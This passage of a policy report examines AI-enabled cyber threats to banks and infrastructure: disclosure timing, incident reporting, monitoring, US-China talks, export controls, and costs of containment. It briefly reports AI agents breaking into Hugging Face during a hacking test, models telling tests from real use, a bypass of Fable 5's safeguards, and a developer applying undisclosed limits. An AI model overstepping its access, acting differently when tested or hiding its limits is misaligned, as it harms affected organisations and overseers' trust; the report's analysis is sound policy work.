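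The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the euro area's largest banks, so they can't easily ignore its letter to their chief executives, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026). In it, Buch tells them to include timetables, resources and named responsibilities in their plans. She also suggests segmentation, strict access rights and exercises that simulate high-speed attacks, but only as actions to consider. ECB supervisors will monitor and compare the plans, and share what they learn.

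Britain has been less formal, with the Bank of England giving banks firm advice for years without setting public deadlines, as Canepa reported for Reuters. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, Michelle Bowman, called in July for a lighter touch on lower-risk uses of AI. Deadlines make it easier to see which banks are late, but they can also encourage a bank to produce a neat plan instead of fixing its hardest problem, so the ECB's follow-up will matter more than the plans.

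### What could limit these defences?

Many defences cost nearly as much for a small bank as for a large one, and the ESRB cites security software, specialist staff and dealing with regulators as examples. Small banks tend to have simpler systems, but they depend more on outside suppliers and have fewer people to install patches. The Bank of England therefore sees a case for shared tools, so that each bank doesn't have to build its own.

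Even large banks have a limited number of specialists. AFME, a trade body for banks in Europe, asked the ECB to delay inspections and the simulated attacks that DORA provides for, arguing that both take up the time of people who should be fixing flaws. The request is reasonable for routine paperwork, and the ECB has moved the deadline for its annual technology questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027. Delaying the simulated attacks is harder to justify, since they can reveal which flaws matter most.

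Old systems are a longer-term problem. Some banks rely on software whose developers no longer support it, so nobody will write a patch when an AI model finds a flaw. The ECB wants banks to replace such software or, where they can't, to put additional controls around it. Replacing it can cause outages, so banks have to test changes carefully, which makes it hard to modernise as quickly as the threat seems to require.

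Banks that defend themselves with AI may also become dependent on a few AI companies. The Bank of England lists this as a risk even in its best scenario. If many banks used one company's model to find flaws and check patches, a mistake in the model or a loss of access could weaken them all at once. The danger is greater in Europe, where ESRB researchers count only one prominent developer, France's Mistral. Banks can reduce the risk by keeping a second supplier ready and making sure their basic defences work without any AI model.

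The most serious limit is that there is little evidence on how well these measures work against attacks at AI speed. The ESRB says no fully effective framework for reducing the risk exists. AISI's simulated attacks had no human defenders, so they can't show how a well-prepared bank would do. In her letter, Buch also tells banks to fix weaknesses that supervisors found in earlier work, including a 2024 cyber stress test, which suggests that some banks had left known problems open for up to two years.

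Supervisors could get better evidence by letting an AI model attack a copy of a bank's network while its security team tries to stop it. They could then compare how long the bank takes to restore payments with how long other banks can manage without them. If restoration takes four days and other banks run short of cash after two, the bank would need better backups, the other banks would need larger cash reserves, or a central bank would have to lend to them for the remaining two days.

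## What should be shared and monitored, and by whom?

A supervisor needs to know what current models can do and how attackers are using them to set a bank a realistic exercise. Companies usually learn this first, and they often have reasons to keep it to themselves. Four kinds of information matter most.

| Information | Who has it first | Who needs it | How fast | What stops it flowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
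| What new models can do | The developer, then government testers | Supervisors and operators of critical systems | Before release | Trade secrets and competition |
| Which flaws exist | Whoever found them | The software's maintainers, then its users | At once for maintainers, after a patch for everyone else | Deliberate secrecy; overloaded maintainers |
| Which attacks are under way | The victim and its security company | Other likely targets | Minutes or hours | Fear of lawsuits; antitrust law; embarrassment |
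| What went wrong afterwards | The victim, its suppliers or the AI developer | Regulators and similar organisations | Days for a first notice, months for a full account | Liability; reputation; incompatible forms |

Keeping a flaw secret protects users until a patch exists, but hiding an attack that has already happened mostly helps the attacker, who can reuse the method on other victims.

### Disclosing a flaw

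Security researchers and software maintainers handle new flaws through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the maintainers and sets a deadline, because without one the maintainers could leave the flaw open indefinitely. Both sides withhold the details until the maintainers have reproduced the problem and released a patch.

Attackers can learn from the patch where the flaw was, and the Firefox attacks built with GLM-5.3 showed how cheaply AI can turn that information into an exploit. Suppose this takes attackers one day. If half of the remaining unpatched machines install the patch each week, about 91% are still exposed when the attack is ready, compared with 50% if half install it each day. Publication therefore helps people with automatic updates much more than it helps a hospital that has to test every change. Adrian and colleagues warn that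 financial institutions in poorer countries may also be slow to install patches, even for software used worldwide.

Holding the patch back is not safe for long either, because attackers may find the flaw themselves. If they have a 10% chance of finding it each month, they have a 27% chance of finding it during a 90-day wait and a 10% chance during a 30-day wait. If AI raises the monthly chance to 30%, those chances rise to 66% and 30%. Anthropic's new, shorter deadlines partly reflect this risk.

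Data cited by Adrian and colleagues also support shorter deadlines. The average time from a flaw's disclosure to its first known exploitation has fallen markedly in recent years. The data may overstate this fall, because flaws disclosed this year that will take two years to exploit are not yet counted. But a growing share of exploited flaws are first exploited on or before the day of disclosure, and in those cases secrecy only keeps defenders uninformed.

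Maintainers can warn a few large operators before releasing a patch, but any recipient might leak the details. If 50 organisations each have a 1% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. Automatic updates work better for machines that can tolerate them, because they shorten the period of exposure without requiring maintainers to tell anyone early.

American cyber defenders are getting less official help in deciding which security flaws are urgent. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that NIST now adds context to only some vulnerability records and that the cybersecurity agency CISA sends fewer alerts. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share information about attacks, blames cuts in staff and funding. The cuts came while the number of recorded flaws more than doubled.

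### Warning others about an attack

Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre. A member that detects an attack sends the centre technical signs of it, such as the attacker's network address or a digital fingerprint of a malicious file. The centre passes these to the other members, whose systems can then block matching traffic and files.

AI strains this arrangement in two ways. First, if an intruder can spread through a network in only 29 minutes, a warning that needs a lawyer's approval may arrive too late. Second, many intruders use stolen accounts instead of malicious files, so there may be no file to fingerprint. Members then have to describe behaviour, such as an account suddenly reading thousands of records, which is harder to match by computer and can reveal more about the victim.

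Lawyers hesitate over sharing information because a company could be sued for what it shares, and competitors who exchange information could break antitrust law. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from both risks when they share signs of a cyber threat with each other or the government. Congress let the Act expire at the end of September 2025 and has since revived it through short extensions, with several lapses in between.

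The Act's current extension runs out on 11 December 2026. A stopgap spending bill introduced in the House on 8 December would extend it again (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). In November, 35 industry groups asked for a ten-year renewal through the annual defence bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Only the House version of that bill includes one. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has refused a long renewal unless Congress also limits the government's power to press social media companies to remove speech. He will lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate next year.

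The short extensions seem to have done limited harm so far. Daniel told Roll Call that there had not been "too much change" in sharing, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. He also wants Congress to update the Act's definitions to cover distillation attacks. He thinks there is a good argument that the present wording already covers much of what AI requires, but a cautious company may not want to test that in court. The definitions also matter for containment, because a developer that spots a network of fake accounts could warn its rivals.

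An information sharing and analysis centre for AI could help. According to the law firm Mintz (2026), the White House's AI Action Plan calls for one that would link CAISI with the Office of the National Cyber Director.

### Reporting what went wrong

A bank that operates in several countries may have to describe one outage on several forms while its staff are still trying to fix it. The FSB's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025) offers a common form with 87 items, of which 39 are optional. The bank identifies itself and the authority, describes the incident, assesses the impact, and reports the cause and lessons learned. It can send a first report with what it knows, then update it. Because computers can read the form, a regulator could combine many reports and notice that several outages began at the same supplier.

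FIRE standardises what a bank reports, but not which incidents it must report or how soon. Each authority decides whether to adopt the format, and the FSB collects no reports itself. It plans to review progress at a workshop in 2027. Adrian and colleagues want consistent reporting thresholds as well as consistent terms, so FIRE supplies only part of what they ask for. Consistent thresholds matter most in a fast attack. If one country requires a report within four hours and its neighbour allows three days, the neighbour may not learn about a flaw in shared software until another of its own banks is attacked.

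The reports also need protection, since they can contain network addresses and details of critical vulnerabilities. The Bank for International Settlements summary *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2026) notes that each authority chooses its own security measures.

AI developers are beginning to face similar duties. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its reporting section, the New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026), requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California allows 15 days in ordinary cases, according to KPMG's summary of the state laws. The summary's examples of critical safety incidents include unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury. On that wording, a developer might not have to report a theft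 that has not yet hurt anyone, even though a government trying to contain the model would need to know about it.

*The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that the state laws also don't specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence the developer must keep. New York could fill some of this gap without a new law, because *§ 1429. Rulemaking authority* (New York State Senate, 2026) lets the state consider requiring more information after an incident.

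### Sharing New York's confidential reports

New York will also receive information about models that nobody outside the developer can test. Large developers must send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. The state's public-records law exempts both these summaries and the incident reports.

In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that New York pass its confidential AI safety reports to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. He cites an incident in July, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that would normally block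 such activity, so public testing of released models could not have given other states any warning.

The proposal fits New York's institutions well. The law firm Davis Polk explains that developers will report incidents to the state's Department of Financial Services. The Act already lets the responsible office send reports to other government bodies. That makes a financial platform quicker to adopt than a new system.

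This arrangement may be less convenient for other states. California's incident reports go to its emergency services office, and an emergency management agency administers the Illinois law. Neither agency is a financial regulator, so both would probably need special access. New York's exemption covers only its own public-records law, so a copy held in another state could be subject to that state's rules. Unless the states settle this first, developers might put less in their summaries. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, so the number of possible recipients could grow.

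### Monitoring as early warning

Tests before release can give the longest warning, but a model's failure to carry out an attack in testing is weak evidence that it is safe. If a model fails all ten attempts at an attack, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who can try a hundred times would almost certainly succeed. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may not show up before release.

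A saturated benchmark, on which the best models score close to the maximum, gives supervisors no warning of further gains in capability. Mythos Preview scored 100% on Cybench, a standard set of hacking tasks, so no later model can do better on it. On a harder test of building attacks on Firefox, the model scored 84%, compared with 15.2% for the previous best model. A supervisor who followed only Cybench would have missed most of that jump and would not see later models become more dangerous. Testers can write harder tasks or measure something with more room to improve, such as the cost of each successful attack.

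Testing also has to continue after release, because people find new ways to get more from a model. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch public leaderboards, code-sharing sites and social media for such methods, and then retest their models. They also report that developers increasingly ask what an attacker with certain resources could achieve in a given time, instead of looking for a model's absolute limit. That question is more useful to a bank, which has to prepare for particular kinds of attacker.

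Testing institutes should run the same tests on each new open-weight model. For hacking, recent lags suggest that a closed model's success gives about four to seven months' notice before an open-weight model can do the same. After that, the best evidence comes from real attacks, since nobody can watch an open-weight model running on a criminal's own computer. Defenders may never learn whether AI was involved, so their response should depend on how fast and how widely attackers are moving.

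Each observation is useful only if somebody has decided in advance what to do about it. These are reasonable starting points:

| Observation | Who probably sees it first | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model completes an attack that no earlier model could | The developer or a testing institute | Vetted defenders get access; supervisors tell banks and utilities to review their plans |
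| An open-weight model passes the same test | A testing institute | Defenders assume that attackers have the ability and finish urgent repairs |
| The best models score near 100% | Testers | Testers replace the benchmark; supervisors treat the danger as unknown, not stable |
| Attackers exploit flaws within a day of a patch | Security companies and sharing centres | Operators patch exposed systems sooner, or disconnect them until they can |
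| Several banks report failures at one supplier | Regulators | Regulators warn its other customers, who prepare their fallbacks |

One trigger of this kind already exists. Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* reports that a New York regulator said the launch of powerful new AI models can require banks and insurers to update their risk assessments. New models appear every few weeks, so banks also need to know which launches call for an update. Adrian and colleagues propose that authorities include capability thresholds in the dashboards they use to track risks to the financial system, and these thresholds could be used to identify those launches.

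### How intrusive is the monitoring?

Most of this monitoring concerns public models, software and institutions that regulators already supervise. Containment requires information about chips, developers and users, roughly in order of increasing intrusiveness. A register of large chip shipments reveals little about anyone's private life. For developers, a proposed second version of New York's law would let regulators look more closely at how companies develop models, require independent audits and possibly limit computing power, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

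Monitoring users is the most intrusive form of monitoring because almost all users are innocent. Suppose a cloud company has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. A filter that flags 99% of the attackers and 0.1% of everyone else would flag 99 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people.

Goemans and colleagues consider three methods for cloud companies: checking customers' identities, scanning some of their activity for signs of misuse, and looking for unusual computing patterns. They think the methods work best together. If a second, independent signal catches 90% of the remaining attackers and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent people, the company has to investigate about 89 attackers and 1,000 innocent people. That is far better than with one signal, but it is still about 11 innocent people for each attacker. Goemans and colleagues also doubt that scanning at the necessary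 scale would be legally and commercially viable, and heavy computing may become too common to stand out.

Resilience can be intrusive as well. The signs of an attack that organizations share may include personal data, and DNA suppliers have to check their customers and keep records for years. But these measures don't require anyone to read what people ask an AI model. They also depend less on how far a capability has spread. Containment requires monitoring more people as a model gets cheaper to run, while a testing institute learns the same thing from an open-weight model however many people have downloaded it.

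## What must countries agree on?

The British government can test a Chinese open-weight model, but it can't stop people from downloading it. Only the authorities in the developer's country could prevent its release. Containment therefore needs an agreement among all the countries whose companies can build a dangerous model, and it ends when any one of them allows a release. If nine countries would restrict a capability for three years but a tenth lets a company publish it after five months, everyone has it after five months. The tenth may gain from this, since its company can pick up customers that companies in the other nine had to turn away.

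A country can start building resilience alone. Suppose it expects ten serious outages a year, seven from attacks on its own organisations and three from attacks on foreign companies that it depends on. If it halves the successful attacks at home, it will have 6.5 outages. If every other country does the same, it will have five. Acting alone would therefore give it 70% of the possible benefit without any other country's agreement. The share would be lower for a small country that relies on foreign companies for most of its software and payment services.

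### Could the United States and China cooperate?

American and Chinese companies build the vast majority of the leading models, so an agreement between the two countries would cover most suppliers. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought together experts from both countries to discuss AI and national security. Four participants have written about whether their governments could cooperate against misuse of AI by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors. They write as experts, so their proposals are not binding.

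In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Kyle Chan argues that the two governments share an interest in protecting their infrastructure and citizens, however hard they compete elsewhere. If only one of them requires safeguards, attackers can use the other country's models, a problem Chan calls "safety arbitrage". He proposes common guidelines on what models should refuse to do in hacking, chemistry and biology. He also wants the governments to share information about people who have tried to misuse models, and to set up emergency hotlines. These would be useful if a criminal group attacked one country and made the attack appear to come from the other.

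The Chinese participants support cooperation but differ over how much to restrict. Qi Haotian prefers small steps, such as similar safeguards that each country adopts separately and limited technical exchanges between regulators. Qi would rather strengthen institutions and safeguards than impose broad limits on the spread of capabilities, because such limits could hold back poorer countries. Zheng Lefeng is closer to the American advocates of containment and wants both countries to keep the most dangerous capabilities away from non-state actors. Zheng also wants them to take their agreement to the United Nations, because attackers could otherwise turn to a third country with weaker rules.

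Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings supports Chan's ideas but doubts that they are enough. Laboratories and computers are harder to find than missile bases, and countries have never agreed on how to verify the treaty banning biological weapons. O'Hanlon thinks such efforts will probably succeed only if the major powers act with a shared purpose, and urges China and Taiwan to find a workable formula for coexistence. If cooperation on AI depends on that, it may take decades. But a narrower agreement may be possible, since Washington and Moscow worked together to secure nuclear material without settling all their disputes.

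Each of Chan's proposals faces a different obstacle. Guidelines on refusals work for hosted models, but users can remove the safeguards from open-weight ones, and Chan does not propose limits on publishing weights. Sharing information about attackers could reveal how a government caught them, and it is awkward when the attackers work for a government, as in the Chinese state-backed campaign that used Claude Code in 2025. Hotlines require the least trust, and the two governments have already adopted a version of this.

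### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, without substantive results. At a summit in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a regular dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026), but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

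Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to compare methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). They would also be able to alert each other directly to serious incidents. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

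A week after Bessent's speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They also need to decide what counts as an incident, including whether the theft of a model's weights counts before anyone has used them in an attack. An alert is most useful at that stage, but the developer's government also has the most reason to stay quiet then.

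Some former American officials favour US-China talks on AI because they could show Washington how far China has advanced and where it is vulnerable (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This argument may help persuade sceptics in Washington, but it gives Chinese officials a reason to say less. The two countries would probably find it easier to compare test methods than results, since a method reveals little about any particular model.

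### China's draft export controls

China's export rules could affect containment more than the talks do. On 16 October, two Chinese ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of controlled exports. It would prohibit exports of 14 and restrict the other 26 (Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*). According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the prohibited group includes AI agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, and the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive state data.

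China's commerce ministry said that its draft AI export controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, including by systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. The controls also protect technology that China considers valuable. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers models deployed abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. This exemption makes sense for containment because developers keep control of the models they host.

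The treatment of open-source models makes less sense if the aim is to prevent misuse. The controls exclude technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, so they would not affect the published weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Future open-source exports of restricted technology would get simplified licensing. A Chinese developer might therefore face more scrutiny for installing a model at one foreign company than for releasing it openly worldwide.

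Even a simplified licence could give Chinese officials a chance to stop a dangerous release, depending on the final rules. Those rules need to make clear whether publishing a model's weights on a Chinese website that foreigners can reach counts as an export. Officials would also have to test the model for dangerous capabilities instead of just checking the paperwork. Beijing has a commercial reason to be lenient, since low prices and improving capabilities have helped Chinese models become more popular abroad. But Reuters reported in July that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

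### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain wants an agreement among the G20, a group of major economies that includes both the United States and China. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
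- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

Only the last aim directly concerns containment, and Burnham has not said how countries would achieve it. A promise to keep AI from bad actors could mean anything from checking customers' identities to banning the release of some model weights. The second and third aims are more specific and would help with either containment or resilience, because both approaches depend on knowing what models can do.

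Burnham promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the G20 met in Miami. He also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, which could help governments that can't test models themselves. However, The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. Independent experts could therefore tell governments how a model behaved in tests without being able to guarantee that the next model would be safe.

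The government is seeking this agreement before it introduces its own dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). It is acting on resilience without waiting for other countries. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend security rules to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. The Budget also added £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

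### What binds countries now?

The broadest existing obligation comes from United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, which predates today's AI models. It requires every state to adopt and enforce laws that stop non-state actors from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. *Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) calls on governments to affirm that this duty extends to AI that could help someone make such weapons. This would give containment a legal basis without a new treaty, but it would not cover most hacking, and governments could still disagree about which laws the resolution requires.

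| Measure | Main approach | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1540 | Containment of weapons | Binds all UN members |
| US chip export controls | Containment | Binding US law |
| Registration of certain technology exports from China | Containment | Binding since 16 October |
| China's longer list of controlled exports | Containment | Draft; consultation closed on 15 November |
| US–China incident channel | Resilience | Political agreement |
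| Manchester Compact | Both | British proposal |
| Common US–China guidelines for models | Containment | Experts' proposal |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Resilience | Not yet law |

None of these measures commits both the United States and China to withholding a dangerous open-weight model. Pan and Cheng suggest making such a commitment more attractive by offering responsible developers tax credits and easier trade in chips, and by imposing tariffs on countries that neglect the risks. Access to more chips would be a strong incentive for China, but it would weaken the effect of American export controls. The United States would have to decide whether keeping its lead matters more than keeping dangerous weights off the internet.

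### Countries with fewer defenders

Banks in emerging economies use much of the same software as banks in rich countries, but often have fewer security specialists and less access to the best defensive tools. Glasswing's expansion in June covered organisations in only 15 countries. Adrian and colleagues add that banks in emerging economies rely more on small vendors for custom financial programs. These vendors tend to take longer to write patches, so a bank can remain exposed even if its staff install every update immediately. AI is less effective at attacking custom programs, though.

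Containment can keep defenders in poorer countries from using the best models, but it also gives these countries more time to fix flaws, which they need more than anyone. Suppose a software company releases a patch today, and attackers get a model that can exploit the flaw in 60 days. A country whose banks finish patching in 30 days is safe, while one whose banks take 120 days is exposed for 60 days. Delaying the model by another 60 days would protect the slower country and make no difference to the faster one. The delay helps only if somebody has found the flaw and written the patch, so poorer countries benefit most when a restriction comes with shared fixes.

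Adrian and colleagues want the IMF and other bodies to provide technical help, including training for supervisors and better data on threats and on which services depend on each other. Where computing power is scarce, they would use advanced AI tools first on the software behind payment systems and other shared financial infrastructure. Fixing one payment program can protect every bank that uses it, including foreign ones, so richer countries would be helping in their own interest.

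Adrian and colleagues also call for common standards on disclosure, accountability and basic safeguards, so that resilience does not depend on the "weakest-link jurisdiction". Without such standards, a technology company could operate from the country with the most lenient rules while serving banks in many others. But a long list of requirements could overwhelm a regulator with only a few specialists, and Adrian and colleagues want rules that account for limited resources. A short list that every country can enforce, such as prompt incident reports and tested backups, would probably do more good than a demanding standard that many adopt but do not enforce.

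### What could inspectors check?

Some promises are easier to check than others.

| Promise | How others could check it | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Not to publish dangerous weights | Test each published model | Private transfers and thefts |
| To block misuse of hosted models | Send forbidden requests from test accounts; audit the developer | Harmful requests that look innocent |
| Not to train models above a set limit | Track chips and inspect data centres | Secret data centres |
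| To report serious incidents | Compare reports with later evidence | Incidents that never come to light |
| To maintain basic cyber defences | Run exercises and independent security tests | Weaknesses outside the test |

A breach of the promise not to publish weights would be among the easiest to detect, because the model would be on the internet, but by then it would be too late to stop the model from spreading. Inspectors would therefore have to test models before release, and a developer might refuse to show an unreleased model to a rival country. Each government could instead test its own developers' models with an agreed set of tasks and publish the results. Other countries could then repeat the tests on any model that was released, to check whether the government had reported its results honestly.

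Secret training is much harder to detect. Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on frontier AI research, a much broader measure than restricting one dangerous capability. Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to find secret projects, and considers unknown data centres the hardest problem. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a discouraging precedent for international inspections, because it lets member countries request a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member country, but none has ever done so. Scher also warns that governments could misuse the inspection methods for surveillance or political repression.

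Promises about resilience need less proof, because a country that exaggerates its defences mainly endangers itself and can fix weaknesses after inspectors find them. This doesn't hold for companies whose software or services many countries use. If a payment provider fails a security test in one country, regulators in the other countries that use it need to know, so an agreement to share test results would be more useful than a general promise of strong defences.

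## What does each approach cost, and who pays?

Containment mainly burdens AI developers and the people who would have used their models, while resilience mainly burdens hospitals, utilities, taxpayers and the victims of attacks that succeed.

| | Containment | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Lost sales and compliance costs; inspectors and diplomacy if the restriction has to last | Staff, patches, backups and stockpiles at thousands of institutions |
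| Liberty | Limits on what people may publish, buy or ask a model to do | Few limits on AI; checks on people who buy DNA and similar materials |
| Competition | Helps companies that have the restricted model | Helps institutions that can afford good defences |
| Legitimate use | Blocks or delays some research and security work | Leaves AI open, though patching and checks slow other work |
| Who pays | Developers and people without access | Hospitals, utilities, taxpayers and victims |
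| Failure | Can expose everyone at once | Happens in many small places, often unnoticed |

### Three marks of an extraordinary intervention

In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan object to containment largely because of its cost to liberty. They list three marks of an extraordinary government intervention:

- It is precautionary, restricting people because of harm that the government expects, not harm that has happened.
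- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

They want stronger justification for a measure the more of these marks it has. They consider chip export controls modest because countries often restrict sensitive exports.

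In June 2026, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a letter that arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the security concern. The government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic had heard of no harm from any such bypass. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone for nearly three weeks.

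The first two marks also fit some resilience measures. A law that makes DNA suppliers screen their orders is precautionary, and it burdens suppliers and scientists who have done nothing wrong. The third mark concerns how a government acts, so a law could remove it. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. The bills now before Congress would create such a process.

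Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that enforcement has to become more intrusive over time. A government that wants to keep a capability rare can't restrict only chips, because people can download open-weight models or use hosted ones. It would also need to restrict both kinds of model, license developers, and perhaps limit where AI researchers may travel. Kapoor and Narayanan ask advocates of containment to say in advance where they would stop.

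The American record is mixed. The Commerce Department made some chip sales to China easier in January 2026, and it lifted the June order before that month ended. But its November rule, which requires overseas data centres serving Chinese companies to identify their end users, is the kind of step we would expect from this argument. The danger of escalation is greater when a government tries to hold back a capability indefinitely than when it accepts that the restriction will end.

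A lasting nonproliferation regime for AI would also be burdensome. The nuclear regime has required an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Kapoor and Narayanan expect resilience to be far less burdensome than strict nonproliferation, though they give no figures for either.

### The cost to legitimate users

Attackers and defenders often ask a model for the same thing. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the June order. The dispute was about "proofs of concept", code that shows a flaw is real, which security teams use to understand and fix flaws. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who saw the findings behind the order, said that any fix to the model would make it less useful to defenders.

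According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's new filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic says that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, the filter deprived defenders of useful help and did very little to hinder attackers.

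The restrictions have affected biologists more. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that at launch the company sent almost all biology questions put to Fable 5 to a weaker model. An update in August cut these diversions by about 85%, mostly by allowing everyday health and educational questions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

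Legitimate biology research is hard to separate from misuse. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic could have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Instead it used a broad filter, which spared most users that delay but left biologists with a weaker tool for longer.

Containment can also reduce users' privacy. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get past the safeguards. ISACA's *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability* notes that, days after the June order, the company changed its privacy terms so that it could ask users to identify themselves. If governments restrict models by nationality again, honest customers everywhere may have to show identity documents.

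Foreign customers have another reason to worry, since an American order can cut them off without notice. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, argue that the order pushed these customers towards Chinese open-weight models. They cite the rise in these models' share of use on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026. Customers may have lost trust, but this figure doesn't measure that loss, because the article appeared less than three weeks after the order and nearly all of the growth must have come earlier.

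### Concentration of power

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restricted access gives too much power to a few companies and government agencies, which decide who can use the best models and which questions the models will answer. Even a public body as powerful as the Federal Reserve went months without access to Mythos.

A developer can also use its position against competitors. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it limited how much the model would help users build advanced language models, and it didn't tell them when a limit applied. After complaints, the company told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make these limits visible. Anthropic had a safety reason for the limits, which make distillation harder, but they also made the model less useful to its rivals. Outsiders can't easily tell which mattered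 more to the company.

Governments can misuse this power too. The Stimson Center points out that the June order followed a public clash between Anthropic and the government over military uses of Claude. The timing doesn't prove that the order was a punishment, but it gives companies a reason to fear that a safety rule could be used to punish them, especially when an official can impose it without explaining why.

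In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor add that concentration creates a security problem. If most applications rely on the same few models, a flaw in one model affects every application built on it, much as worms spread through the many computers running Windows in the 2000s. Concentration would also leave fewer researchers with the deep access to advanced models that safety work needs.

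Ending restrictions would solve only part of this problem. Few companies could afford to train a leading system even if the law allowed anyone to. A wider release of Mythos would have let more people use it, but Anthropic would still have controlled it. Publishing the weights would have spread power much further, but that is the step advocates of containment most want to prevent.

The Stimson Center also argues that restrictions divert money and attention from patching and better infrastructure. Its main evidence is the Trump administration's proposal to cut $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The proposal shows that the government is neglecting its defences, but it doesn't show that the money went to enforcing restrictions. The Center also concedes that temporarily restricting Mythos may have been right because it was the first model of its kind.

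### The precedent of encryption

Critics of containment often cite the American controls on encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (2015), published by New America, a think tank that favours strong encryption, describes how the government treated encryption software as a munition until 1996. Companies usually couldn't export products with keys longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a powerful computer to try them all. Each extra bit doubles that number, so a 56-bit key has about 65,000 times as many.

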